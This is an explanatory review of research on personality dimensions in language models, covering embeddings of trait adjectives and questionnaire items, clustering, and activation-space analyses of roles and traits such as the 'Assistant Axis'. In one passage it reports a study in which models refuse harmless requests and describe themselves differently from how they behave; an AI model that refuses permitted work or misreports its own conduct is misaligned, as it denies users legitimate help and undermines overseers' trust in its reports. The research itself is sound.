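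Some of the ten factors clearly depend on the cast of characters. One runs from "womanly" and "feminine" to "gentlemanlike" and "masculine". GPT-4 applied gendered words rigidly, and almost all the male characters rated both "ladylike" and "unladylike" as extremely inaccurate.

Mercer and colleagues also tried a second set of characters, most of them in professional jobs. GPT-4 had tended to give these characters mild faults, such as bad time management. The best solution had eight factors, none of them honesty. For the census-based set, the researchers had made sure that the biographies included worse faults, and the first factor was dishonesty. A small change to the biographies therefore determined whether the trait that distinguishes HEXACO from the Big Five appeared as a factor.

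| Data | Adjectives | What differs between rows | Variance explained by five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (1996) | 435 familiar words | Rater and person rated | 22.4% |
| Cutler and Condon | The same 435 | Position in the model's vector | 51.8% |
| Suh and colleagues | 100 Big Five markers | Story, written to a Big Five profile | 74.3% |
| Mercer and colleagues | About 1,700 | Character played by GPT-4 | 19.5% |

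The percentages in the last column are weak evidence of which data set is closest to five-dimensional. A short list of near-synonyms gives high percentages because a few components can cover it, and human ratings give low ones partly because individual raters are inconsistent. The column before it matters more, because PCA can only find variation that the rows contain. Cutler and Condon's components describe how adjectives differ in the settings where people use them, since the rows in their data are not people or characters.

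### Clustering trait words

Some researchers have tested whether trait words fall into natural groups, rather than looking for factors. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, took 2,818 adjectives from the lists behind the Big Five and embedded them with a model that had been further trained on personality text. They grouped the embeddings with K-means, which starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

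Six groups gave the best balance of separation and cohesion, but they did not look like personality traits. The tightest group contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable". These words all have a negative tone and a negative prefix. Bouguettaya and Stuart concluded that basic features of the words had shaped the groups more than psychology had.

They then counted adjectives in up to a million Reddit comments. A single negative group accounted for more than 83% of the mentions in most communities, so the groups barely distinguished one community from another. Five groups built from standard Big Five adjectives distinguished them better. Conscientiousness words, for instance, were most common in a forum about ADHD, and neuroticism words in one about marriage.

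The Big Five only narrowly beat the six groups, although the paper presents this as a victory for the Big Five. On a test of how closely each scheme matched 300 questionnaire items, the Big Five scored 0.312 and the six groups 0.308. The items came from a Big Five questionnaire, which should have given the Big Five an advantage. Another set of groups, based on the adjectives that appeared on Reddit, scored 0.297, but the paper gives two incompatible accounts of how common those groups were. When Bouguettaya and Stuart clustered the questionnaire items, they recovered four of the Big Five but not extraversion, which was one of the three traits that Cutler and Condon had recovered most reliably. This disagreement probably reflects the methods more than it reflects personality.

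Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025) got the opposite result in *Embedded Personalities*. They clustered 100 adjectives using Word2Vec, an older type of model that gives each word a single fixed vector. Five groups fitted best, and these matched the Big Five with few exceptions. However, the researchers had chosen 20 adjectives for each trait, and had got half of the list by asking ChatGPT for Big Five adjectives. They acknowledge that they still need to rule out the possibility that the list influenced the result.

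It also helps that the list covers only one end of each trait. It includes "organized" and "tidy" but not "sloppy", and "kind" and "caring" but not "cruel". The list is therefore essentially five sets of near-synonyms, which a method that groups similar words should be able to find.

*Semantic Factor Analysis* (Müller, 2026) used 50 adjectives covering both ends of each trait, and they grouped by trait much less cleanly. On average, only 52% of the adjectives fell into the same group as the others from their trait. The figure was 30% for agreeableness, whose words included both "warm" and "rude".

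Müller raised the average to 62.5% by multiplying each word's vector by the mean score that 55 people had given to a matching questionnaire item. It is unclear why this would help, because an item's mean measures how strongly people agreed with it overall, not whether those who agreed with it also agreed with other items, and personality factors are derived from those correlations. With the weighted vectors, four groups fitted better than five, but even the four groups were barely separated, with a separation score of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

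### Embeddings, K-means or the lexical hypothesis?

K-means probably caused most of these failures, because it always returns groups, whether or not any exist. Suppose trait words lay evenly around a circle. PCA would correctly find two dimensions, while K-means with six centres would cut the circle into six arbitrary slices. Real trait words may be arranged more like this circle than like separate clumps. Replication Index gives the example of "assertive", which can describe extraversion, low agreeableness and perceived competence at once. Factor analysis can give such a word a loading on each factor, but K-means has to put it in one group.

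Opposites are another problem for k-means. In factor analysis, "kind" and "cruel" can be the two ends of one dimension, but k-means has to put them either in different groups, as if they were unrelated, or in the same group, as if they meant the same thing.

Bouguettaya and Stuart raise the possibility that personality doesn't cluster in a way that K-means can detect. They got similar results with other clustering methods and two other embedding models, which makes it less likely that one particular algorithm or model explains the results. But the other clustering methods also look for groups, so they could also miss structure that doesn't form groups.

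The embeddings also contribute to the problem. A vector for an isolated word can reflect its spelling or its other senses, and Word2Vec has only one vector for "reserved", whether it describes a person or a table. Cutler and Condon avoided much of this by using a sentence that made clear the adjective described someone's personality.

These studies barely test the lexical hypothesis, which does not claim that trait words form tidy clusters, or that words with similar meanings describe traits that occur together in the same people. A fairer test of PCA and K-means would run both on the same vectors for the same full list of adjectives.

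Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb come closest to this, though their word list is short. They found five groups with k-means, but the first principal component of the same vectors ran from politeness and compassion to anxiety and volatility. Trait words can therefore form five groups and still vary mostly from pleasant to unpleasant, so the number of groups and the number of dimensions can differ without contradiction.

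### From words to behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns how trait words relate to one another in text. DeBERTa filled in the blanks without taking on a persona. A model could place "anxious" near "rude" because both are criticisms, and still write a convincing character who is anxious and very polite. Suh and colleagues tested something closer to judging a stranger from a story, which also differs from acting like that stranger.

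Mercer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to speak in character only when rating itself, and self-ratings may be a poor guide to what a model does. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models typically do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers produced five factors that replicated very well, but what the models reported still differed from how they behaved. To find out whether a model keeps traits distinct while it plays a character, researchers need measurements taken during the performance, such as trait vectors from its activations.

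## Do questionnaires from different frameworks overlap in embedding space?

Researchers can embed questionnaire items as easily as adjectives, and items usually have clearer meanings. Items also make frameworks easier to compare, because scales from the Big Five, HEXACO and Schwartz's values all become vectors in one space, even if no group of people has answered all three.

### Misleading names

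Psychologists have known for over a century that a scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, found pairs of scales that could lead to jingle and jangle fallacies. Two questionnaires, modelled on the Six Factor Personality Questionnaire and the Hogan Personality Inventory, each have a scale called "orderliness". The first scale covers cleanliness ("leave a mess in my room") and the second covers tradition and habit ("dislike routine"), so treating them as interchangeable would be a jingle fallacy. A Big Five "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale modelled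 on the Jackson Personality Inventory share seven items, including "follow a schedule", so treating them as separate traits would be a jangle fallacy.

There are many opportunities for both mistakes. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) cites a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's test database, most of them rarely used.

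A language model could also be misled by the names of scales. HEXACO and the Big Five define agreeableness differently, so a model would be wrong to treat their agreeableness scales as identical because they share a name. The conscientiousness and organization scales should have nearly the same vector even though their names differ.

### How Wulff and Mata compared 459 scales

Wulff and Mata's main study, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of 4,452 items that make up 459 scales with 277 different construct names. They fine-tuned MPNet, a small embedding model, on 200,000 pairs of items with known correlations between people's answers. The model turned each item into a vector of 768 numbers. They averaged the vectors of each scale's items to get a vector for the scale, embedded each construct name, and calculated the cosine between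 every pair of scales and every pair of names.

They then compared the cosines with correlations in people's answers to five questionnaires, including Big Five and HEXACO ones. On data left out of training, the predicted and observed correlations correlated at 0.64 for items and 0.63 for scales, and the scale predictions were off by 0.12 to 0.14 on average. On the training data, the correlations were 0.96 for items and 0.92 for scales, so only the results on left-out data are a fair guide to how the model would do with a new questionnaire.

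The test has two limitations. Wulff and Mata predicted only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Each of the five data sets covered a single questionnaire, so the test mainly shows that the model can relate scales within a framework. It is weaker evidence that the model can relate scales from different frameworks, such as a HEXACO scale and a Big Five scale.

To find jingle and jangle fallacies, Wulff and Mata set cut-offs for "same" and "different" by assuming that the collection contained between 5 and 100 real constructs. With 100 equally common constructs, about 1% of scale pairs would measure the same one, so they counted the most similar 1% as the same (a cosine of at least 0.64). With five constructs, 80% of pairs would measure different ones, so they counted the least similar 80% as different (a cosine of at most 0.37). They set cut-offs for the names in the same way. With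 these cut-offs, they found 340 possible jingle and 164 possible jangle fallacies.

These counts depend heavily on the assumptions. There are 105,111 pairs of scales, so the 1% rule would count about 1,050 of them as "the same" whatever the scales contained, and the embeddings determine only which pairs those are.

Many of the possible jangle fallacies are also less surprising than they sound, because the questionnaires in the collection often reuse items. The two scales in a pair shared an average of 3.8 items out of a possible 9.7, and only seven pairs had no items in common.

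Wulff and Mata then tried to simplify the whole collection by grouping similar scales and giving each group the best-fitting name that was still available. With 68 groups, this solution used 75% fewer names and reduced the number of fallacies by 58%, from 540 under the original names to 228. The paper gives the original total as 504 elsewhere, without explaining the difference.

The 68 are groups, not dimensions, and the number depends on a limit Wulff and Mata chose. They wanted a solution with no more than 100 groups, and without that limit the best one had 150. But the result suggests that embeddings preserve many distinctions finer than the Big Five.

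Other methods can hide those distinctions. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) located the Big Five in a space defined by three properties of emotion words: how pleasant, intense and dominant the emotion is. Such a map can show that two traits have a similar emotional tone, but it leaves out any difference between them that is unrelated to emotion.

### Do survey correlations come from the wording?

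In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue that many survey findings follow mostly from what the statements mean, an idea they call the semantic theory of survey response. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, because the first statement implies the second. Less obviously, people who say they like their job also say they don't want to quit, and a researcher may report this as a discovery about motivation when it mostly follows from what the two statements mean.

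Two older language tools, one trained on news articles and press releases and the other based on a dictionary-like database, measured how similar the questionnaire items were in wording. In the largest workplace sample, 1,649 employees of a financial company rated their managers on a leadership questionnaire, and similarity in wording explained 79% of the variance in the correlations between items. In two other workplace surveys, it explained 53% and 47%.

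The 79% is probably too high. Of the 990 pairs of items, 264 correlated negatively, and the language tools could not detect opposites. The researchers therefore made the predictions negative for nearly all pairs that involved two passive styles of leadership, which gave the correct sign for 255 of the 264. That was a reasonable use of leadership theory, but the negative signs did not come from the language tools.

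*Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a later review, claims that semantic algorithms can predict 80–90% of response patterns. The 2014 study reached that range in two of its samples, but only when its regression included which scale each item belonged to. That regression exactly matched the average correlation for every pair of scales, which any regression with a separate term for each pair does automatically. The match is therefore not evidence that the wording predicted the averages.

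Arnulf and colleagues found an exception in their data. When 5,332 business students took a 60-item Big Five test, wording explained only 0.4% of the variance in the correlations. The researchers had expected a weak result because personality test developers deliberately ask about varied behaviour instead of rephrasing one question.

Better embeddings match people's answers more closely. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, embedded a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with a much larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and compared the embeddings with answers from 874,434 people. The similarity between two items' embeddings correlated at 0.46 with how similarly people answered them, which explains about 21% of the variance. The 2014 result was therefore partly due to weaker tools, though most of the variance is still unexplained.

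Some correlations come from people's lives rather than from wording. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. The descriptions of these symptoms have little in common, but the same people tend to have both, possibly for bodily reasons.

The semantic theory resembles D'Andrade and Shweder's claim that personality ratings reflect the meanings of words. If the theory were entirely true of personality, a model that captured the meanings of the items would reproduce the human correlations almost automatically, and reproducing them would be little evidence that the model had learned about people. Because the theory is only partly true, a model also has to learn which traits tend to occur together, which it could do from text that describes people or from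 survey data.

### Predicting correlations for unfamiliar scales

In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) built SurveyBot3000 from a version of MPNet. They first trained it to recognise contradictions, then to predict correlations between items from publicly available surveys. They tested it on scales it had not seen.

For the main test, they picked 246 items from personality, clinical, social and occupational psychology and from attitude surveys. They published the model's predictions for pairs of items before collecting answers from 470 Americans. Their planned rules for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 people, so they relaxed the rules and kept 387. This choice made little difference to the results.

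| Prediction | SurveyBot3000 | Same model without the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The figures measure how closely the predicted correlations matched the observed ones. All but the 0.50 are adjusted for sampling error in the human data. Scales are easier to predict because quirks in the wording of single items average out. Accuracy for pairs of items also varied by subject area, from 0.34 for attitudes to 0.75 for occupational psychology.

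This is better evidence about overlap between frameworks than Wulff and Mata's test, because the same people answered scales from many research traditions. It also shows that general-purpose embeddings miss much of the overlap that a model can learn from survey data.

An accuracy of 0.84 across all pairs still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one pair. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive predicted correlation between two scales is about as precise as a correlation measured in a study of 20 people. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77. The model can therefore find scales that might be redundant, but researchers would need human data to confirm the redundancy.

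PersonalityMap, a rival model, reportedly performs about as well as SurveyBot3000. Hommel and Arslan caution that the comparison used data that SurveyBot3000 had been trained on, and that PersonalityMap is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check what data it was trained on.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, studied chat models' written answers rather than embeddings. They gave the models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched the human pattern (R² above 0.89), and did so better than predictions based on similarity of meaning. Chat models therefore seem to draw on more information about which traits go together than the wording of the items alone provides.

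### The problem of opposites

The main weakness of ordinary embeddings is that they place opposites close together. In Hommel and Arslan's example, the original model gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". The second pair is contradictory, but both statements describe how a person behaves in company.

Most questionnaires include reversed items, where agreement counts against the trait. For example, people's answers to "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" correlate negatively. Yanitski and Westbury found that opposite items from the same Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for items from different traits, so the embeddings barely distinguished the two kinds of pairs.

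Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Flipping the vector.** Multiplying a reversed item's vector by −1 mimics reverse-scoring, but it also reverses everything else in the vector, including the topic. In earlier work that Yanitski and Westbury review, flipping helped to recover the structure of a Big Five questionnaire but consistently lost the emotionality factor in HEXACO. In their own test, it did not improve the match with people's raw answers.
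- **Rewriting the item.** *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used ChatGPT to rephrase reversed items positively before embedding them. This avoids the problem, but the new item may not mean exactly the opposite of the old one, and the method can't show whether a model understands the original.
- **Training on contradictions.** Hommel and Arslan used about 570,000 pairs of sentences and gave contradictory pairs negative target values. The model still made 67% of its predictions positive, compared with 59% of the correlations in people. Correcting all the signs by hand would have raised its accuracy for items from 0.57 to 0.68, before adjusting for sampling error.
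- **Subtracting the average.** Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, averaged the vectors of all the items in a questionnaire and subtracted the result from each one. This removes what the items have in common and allows negative similarities.

Pellert and colleagues tested the last method on a 57-item questionnaire that divides Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with conflicting values such as conformity and self-direction on opposite sides, so negative correlations are essential to it. After the subtraction, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with human data from 49 countries, and the values formed the circle.

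Negative similarities alone would not have been impressive, because subtracting the average guarantees them. The adjusted vectors y₁, y₂, …, yₙ add up to zero, so

0 = |y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ|² = Σ|yᵢ|² + 2Σ yᵢ·yⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of items. The squared lengths are positive, so the products for the pairs must add up to a negative number. This would happen even with a questionnaire whose items all correlated positively in people. The match with the human pattern is what makes the result for values convincing.

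For the Big Five and HEXACO, Pellert and colleagues reported only that the subtraction produced a wider range of similarities, which is much weaker evidence. They also say that reversed items still need a better solution. (Their values questionnaire was an easier case, because its negative correlations are between different values and not between opposite statements about the same one.)

### When is merging a distortion?

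Personality frameworks also overlap in people, so a model that places two scales close together distorts them only if it makes them more alike than people's answers do. Yanitski and Westbury describe a preliminary study in which embeddings grouped items about perseverance, part of a trait called grit, with items about conscientiousness. This grouping looks accurate because grit and conscientiousness are strongly correlated in people.

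In a more doubtful case from Yanitski and Westbury's own analysis, two of the five factors mixed most of the extraversion items with five agreeableness items. Both traits involve warmth and sociability, but their correlation in people is usually not very strong. It was 0.27 in Schimmack's online sample, or about 7% shared variance. People's answers to the same 50 items also produced a clearer agreeableness factor, and the closest embedding factor had a congruence of only 0.52 with it. The embeddings therefore seem to blend the two traits more than people's answers do.

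Arnulf and colleagues report the average correlation between items about each leadership style and items about results such as extra effort, which makes it possible to quantify the excess.

| Leadership style | Correlation in people | Predicted from wording | Shared variance in people | Predicted shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to individual employees | 0.54 | 0.48 | 29% | 23% |
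| Watching for mistakes | 0.16 | 0.42 | 3% | 18% |

In the first row, the prediction is high but slightly below the human figure, so the wording does not exaggerate the overlap. In the second row, the predicted correlation is 0.26 too high, and the predicted shared variance is about seven times the real figure. A model that relied on wording would wrongly predict that managers who watch for mistakes get much better results than their employees report.

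Imprecision can't explain the prediction of 0.42 in the second row. Imprecise predictions tend to drift towards the average, which can make weak correlations look exaggerated. But the average correlation between random pairs of items was 0.18, so drift would have produced a prediction close to that.

This method can only find pairs that a model merges too much relative to other pairs. A cosine is not a correlation, and two unrelated items may have a cosine of 0.57, so researchers have to convert one scale into the other. Arnulf and colleagues used a regression, which makes the average prediction equal the average human correlation, and Wulff and Mata rescaled their similarities to match the human average. If a model made every pair of traits too similar by the same amount, either step would hide this.

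Answers that a model writes as different people don't need this conversion, because researchers can calculate their correlations the same way as for human answers. But a high R² between the model's correlations and the human ones doesn't rule out excessive merging. Suppose three pairs of scales correlate at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in people and at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a model's answers. The R² is 1, yet each pair shares four times as much variance in the model's answers as in people's. Regressing the model's correlations on the human ones would reveal the exaggeration, because the slope is 2 instead of 1.

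## How many dimensions do a model's characters and traits span in its activations?

To learn how a model represents a character while playing it, researchers record the model's activations as it answers questions in that character's voice. Embeddings of questionnaire items, by contrast, come from a model that is only reading. Two studies from 2026 recorded activations for hundreds of roles and traits. Both found that a few directions account for most of the variation, but the leading directions differed between the studies.

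### The characters that three models can play

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models can play: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to help draw up 275 roles, from "gamer" and "consultant" to "ghost" and "hive". Claude also wrote five instructions for each role and 240 questions shared by all the roles, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The researchers collected one response to each question under each instruction, or 1,200 per role.

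Models don't always take on an assigned role, so Lu and colleagues used a judge model to sort the responses. They kept only those in which the model played the role fully and those in which it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified itself as an AI. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in each group. A role with enough responses of both kinds therefore gave two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

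They ran PCA on these role vectors, and later on vectors for 240 traits. The table gives the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance in each model.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for roles | Components for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

"Low-dimensional" describes Gemma better than Llama, whose 19 components are more than three times the number of traits in HEXACO. Llama had the fewest role vectors, so the number of vectors can't explain why it had more components. Llama is also the largest of the three models, but three models from different companies are too few to show an effect of size.

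The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. Roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" lie at one end, and "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" at the other. Lu and colleagues computed each role's cosine with the first component in each model, then correlated these values between each pair of models. Every correlation was above 0.92.

They also recorded the models' activations when answering the same questions as themselves, rather than in a role. With each component scaled so that the roles spanned 0 to 1, this default activation was 0.03 from the end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other leading components. They therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the default assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to play. They define the "Assistant Axis" more directly, as the mean default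 activation minus the mean activation for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

Steering the models slightly away from the assistant end of this axis made them more likely to adopt another identity, and steering them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues interpreted the other components by looking at which roles lay at each end, so those interpretations have weaker support.

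Those other components are also less similar across the three models, so the models share only one clear axis. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" and "amateur", and the two versions correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component runs from "chef" and "bartender" to "theorist" and "synthesizer", and its third is nearly perpendicular to the third in Qwen and Llama.

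Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not had the later training that creates the assistant. They gave it responses that the assistant version had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, and the researchers conclude that the axes probably come from the original training on text. The test shows that the base model represents the same differences between finished responses, but not that it would produce the same range of characters, because the assistant version wrote the responses.

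The researchers built each trait vector by contrasting instructions to show the trait with instructions to avoid it. The first component ran from traits such as "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to traits such as "mercurial", "flippant" and "impulsive". Trait components were more consistent across models than role components, and correlations between any two models were at least 0.70 for each of the first three trait components.

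This first trait component looks much like stability, one of the two broad factors that Digman found in people. The second, which in Llama runs from "reserved" and "grounded" to "dramatic" and "artistic", has something in common with Digman's other factor, plasticity. But the calm, conscientious end of the first component is also the socially desirable end, and where a well-trained assistant should be. PCA alone can't distinguish whether the first component reflects stability, social desirability or assistant training.

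### A comparison with human impressions

Geng and colleagues built their map to compare it with human data, which Lu and colleagues did not do. They used the public ratings of fictional characters, in which volunteers placed characters on scales between two poles, such as "cowardly" and "brave". The researchers kept 385 scales after dropping those that did not concern personality, such as height and nationality, and those with too few characters near the poles or too few usable responses from the model.

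The model was Qwen 2.5 7B. For each scale, another model wrote ten situations in which people at the two poles would act differently. Qwen then responded to each situation as five characters from each pole. For "cunning", for example, the researchers told Qwen that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* and that he was known for being cunning. Three attempts at each combination of situation and character gave 150 responses per pole. A judge model kept the responses that clearly expressed the intended pole, and the researchers calculated the trait vectors from those.

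To compare the model with people, Geng and colleagues made two grids, each with a row and a column for every scale. An entry in the human grid is the correlation between two scales across 2,000 characters. The matching entry in the model's grid is the correlation between two trait vectors across their 3,584 numbers. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between matching entries:

r = correlation of Hᵢⱼ with Mᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i < j

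Here H is the human grid and M the model's. The correlation would be 1 if the model's entries rose in exact proportion to the human ones, and about 0 if the two grids were unrelated. Each scale appears in 384 of the 73,920 pairs, so the entries are not independent and the usual significance test does not apply. The researchers instead shuffled the scales in the model's grid 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.004, while the correlation without shuffling was 0.765.

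Near-synonyms could have produced much of this correlation, since a model that only represented words like "kind" and "caring" as similar would get many pairs right. Geng and colleagues therefore linked scales whose absolute correlation in the human ratings was at least 0.8, and removed every pair within a linked cluster. This removed about a fifth of the pairs, and the Mantel correlation fell only to 0.708.

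The choice of characters is a more serious problem. Geng and colleagues used the same human ratings to pick the characters for each prompt and, later, for comparison. If people rate the same villains as both cunning and cruel, the model plays those villains for both scales, which makes the two vectors similar. A comparison on the 220 scales that worked with all three kinds of prompt shows how much this might matter. Prompts with both the character and the trait gave 0.775, those with only the character gave 0.707, and those with only the trait gave 0.635.

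The last figure, 0.635, is the safest estimate of what the model has learned about traits independently of the human ratings. Squaring it gives 40% shared variance, compared with 60% for the combined prompts. The estimate may be somewhat low, because Qwen often resisted acting out harmful traits when the prompt did not name a character, which could have made those vectors less accurate. Even so, it is a strong match across hundreds of scales.

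The agreement was strongest for scales with obvious behavioural signs, such as empath–psychopath. It was near zero for some of the odder scales, such as "Coke–Pepsi", where there was probably little for the model to match.

In a PCA of the 385 trait vectors, the first component explained 37% of the variance, the second explained 22%, and no other reached 10%. The first separates "knowledgeable", "diligent" and "precise" from "ignorant", "lazy" and "vague", and the second separates "warm" and "forgiving" from "cold" and "vengeful". These components are close to competence and warmth, the two axes that Rosenberg found in people's judgments. Geng and colleagues also tested the vectors on dialogue by 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. The resulting character profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings, so the vectors generalize modestly to other text.

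### Why the leading axes differ

One study's first axis runs from ghosts to consultants, and the other's runs from the ignorant to the knowledgeable. The studies used different models, which may explain some of this difference, but how the researchers constructed their vectors probably explains more.

Lu and colleagues partly built similarity to the assistant into their data. By definition, the "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role differ in whether the model still identifies itself as an AI. Since 275 roles yielded 377 vectors in Llama and 463 in Qwen, at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed both versions. The list also includes many spirits and monsters, which are very unlike an assistant. A PCA on the fully played roles alone would show how much of the first component comes from sorting roles into these two versions.

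In the study by Geng and colleagues, Qwen played a fictional character at both poles of every scale, so subtracting one pole from the other should remove most of the contrast between playing a character and being the assistant. The trait vectors of Lu and colleagues may keep this contrast, because one side of the subtraction is often close to the assistant's normal manner. For example, a model that avoids being flippant or bitter sounds much like its usual self. This would explain why the assistant's traits turned up on the first component there too.

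Other sets of vectors give different axes. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a mixed set of personas, including cultural identities and writing styles, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 171 emotions in a version of Gemma.

| Set of vectors | First component | Second component |
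|---|---|---|
| 275 roles | Ghost to consultant | Differs between models |
| 240 traits | Calm to mercurial | Literal to metaphorical, in two of three models |
| 385 scales from fiction | Knowledgeable to ignorant | Warm to cold |
| Mixed personas | Refusing to frustrated | Chinese to Indian culture |
| 171 emotions | Cheerful to terrified | Outraged to serene |

PCA's leading axis necessarily depends on which characters are included. The three imaginary characters with role vectors (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2) gave eigenvalues of 18 and 6, so the first coordinate was the leading axis, with 75% of the variance. If a researcher adds two more characters, at (0, 4) and (0, −4), without changing the model, the average is still zero, but the squared second coordinates now sum to 38. The second coordinate becomes the leading axis, with 68% of the variance.

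The number of components also depends on which personas the researchers sample. The same researchers, using the same layer of Llama, needed 19 components for roles but seven for traits. A count of a model's persona dimensions is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the personas sampled.

People's ratings have the same weakness, as the disputes over word lists show. Lexical researchers at least began with a dictionary, whose words came from generations of speakers working without any theory of personality. Claude produced the roles, instructions and questions for Lu and colleagues, so any kind of person Claude tends to leave out would be missing from all three. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data miss some dimensions. They think the small number of components suggests they captured the important ones, but a narrow list of roles would also give a small number.

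### What the averages leave out

A role vector is an average over as many as 1,200 responses. To see what this removes, imagine splitting the activation for role r on question q into parts:

a(r, q) = overall mean + role(r) + question(q) + interaction(r, q) + noise

The interaction is the part of a role's behavior on a question that its general manner and the question itself would not predict. By definition, it averages to zero over the questions, so averaging removes it along with the noise. Suppose one character is blunt with superiors and gentle with children, and another is the reverse. If they are equally blunt on average, their role vectors could be identical, even though the characters are noticeably different.

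Averaging over situations is a fair way to treat a model, since human trait scores do the same, but psychologists average answers into scores only after finding their factors from the separate answers. A closer equivalent would keep all 66,000 combinations of role and question separate, subtract each question's average, and count the components that recur when the instructions are reworded. It would probably find more dimensions.

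The 70% also refers only to differences between averaged roles. For ordinary use, Lu and colleagues analyzed 18,777 assistant responses from a public collection of chats and found that between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation lay along their persona components, depending on the model. They think the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

The share should be low, because the model mostly plays the same character throughout while the subject keeps changing. If anything, it is surprisingly high. Components that described only character should vary little when the character stays the same, so these probably also respond to the topic or the type of task. Gemma's second component, which runs from chefs and bartenders to theorists, could easily reflect what the characters talk about as well as what they are like.

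### Small components can matter

Researchers who stop counting dimensions at 70% or 90% of the variance can miss important ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input, one depending on a simple feature and the other on a complex one. The network got both right every time on new inputs. In the layer just before the answers, the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. A plot of the leading components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no trace of the complex one, although the network relied on both equally.

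Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up accounting for more of the variance. Features that are common in the training data also account for more of it. A network can represent a complex feature in several ways, which spreads that feature's variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

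If this carries over to personality, the leading components would tend to capture features that are easy to detect and common in text, such as a formal or theatrical voice. Honesty-humility shows mainly when someone could gain by cheating, so it might take up only a very small component, yet still determine whether a character returns the extra change a cashier gives them by mistake.

Comparisons of similarity grids have the same bias. In experiments that Lampinen and colleagues describe, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the simple task. A Mantel correlation of 0.765 could therefore hide large differences on subtler traits. Geng and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the first component from every trait vector. The correlation with the human grid was still 0.61, so the smaller components also contain a lot of the human pattern.

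Their participation ratio, 5.16, depends little on how the variance is spread among those smaller components. The ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so the two largest nearly determine it. The rest account for about 41% of the variance. If that 41% were spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio would be about 5.0, and over 300 directions it would be about 5.5. The number of components needed to account for 90% of the variance, which was 21, is more informative here.

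PCA is also limited because its directions must be perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that real features often overlap, and cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering. Two traits that correlate in people, such as agreeableness and honesty-humility, could not both appear as components even if a model had an accurate direction for each.

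### Finer features and a larger model

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The features don't have to be perpendicular, and a feature can be useful even if it adds little to the total variance.

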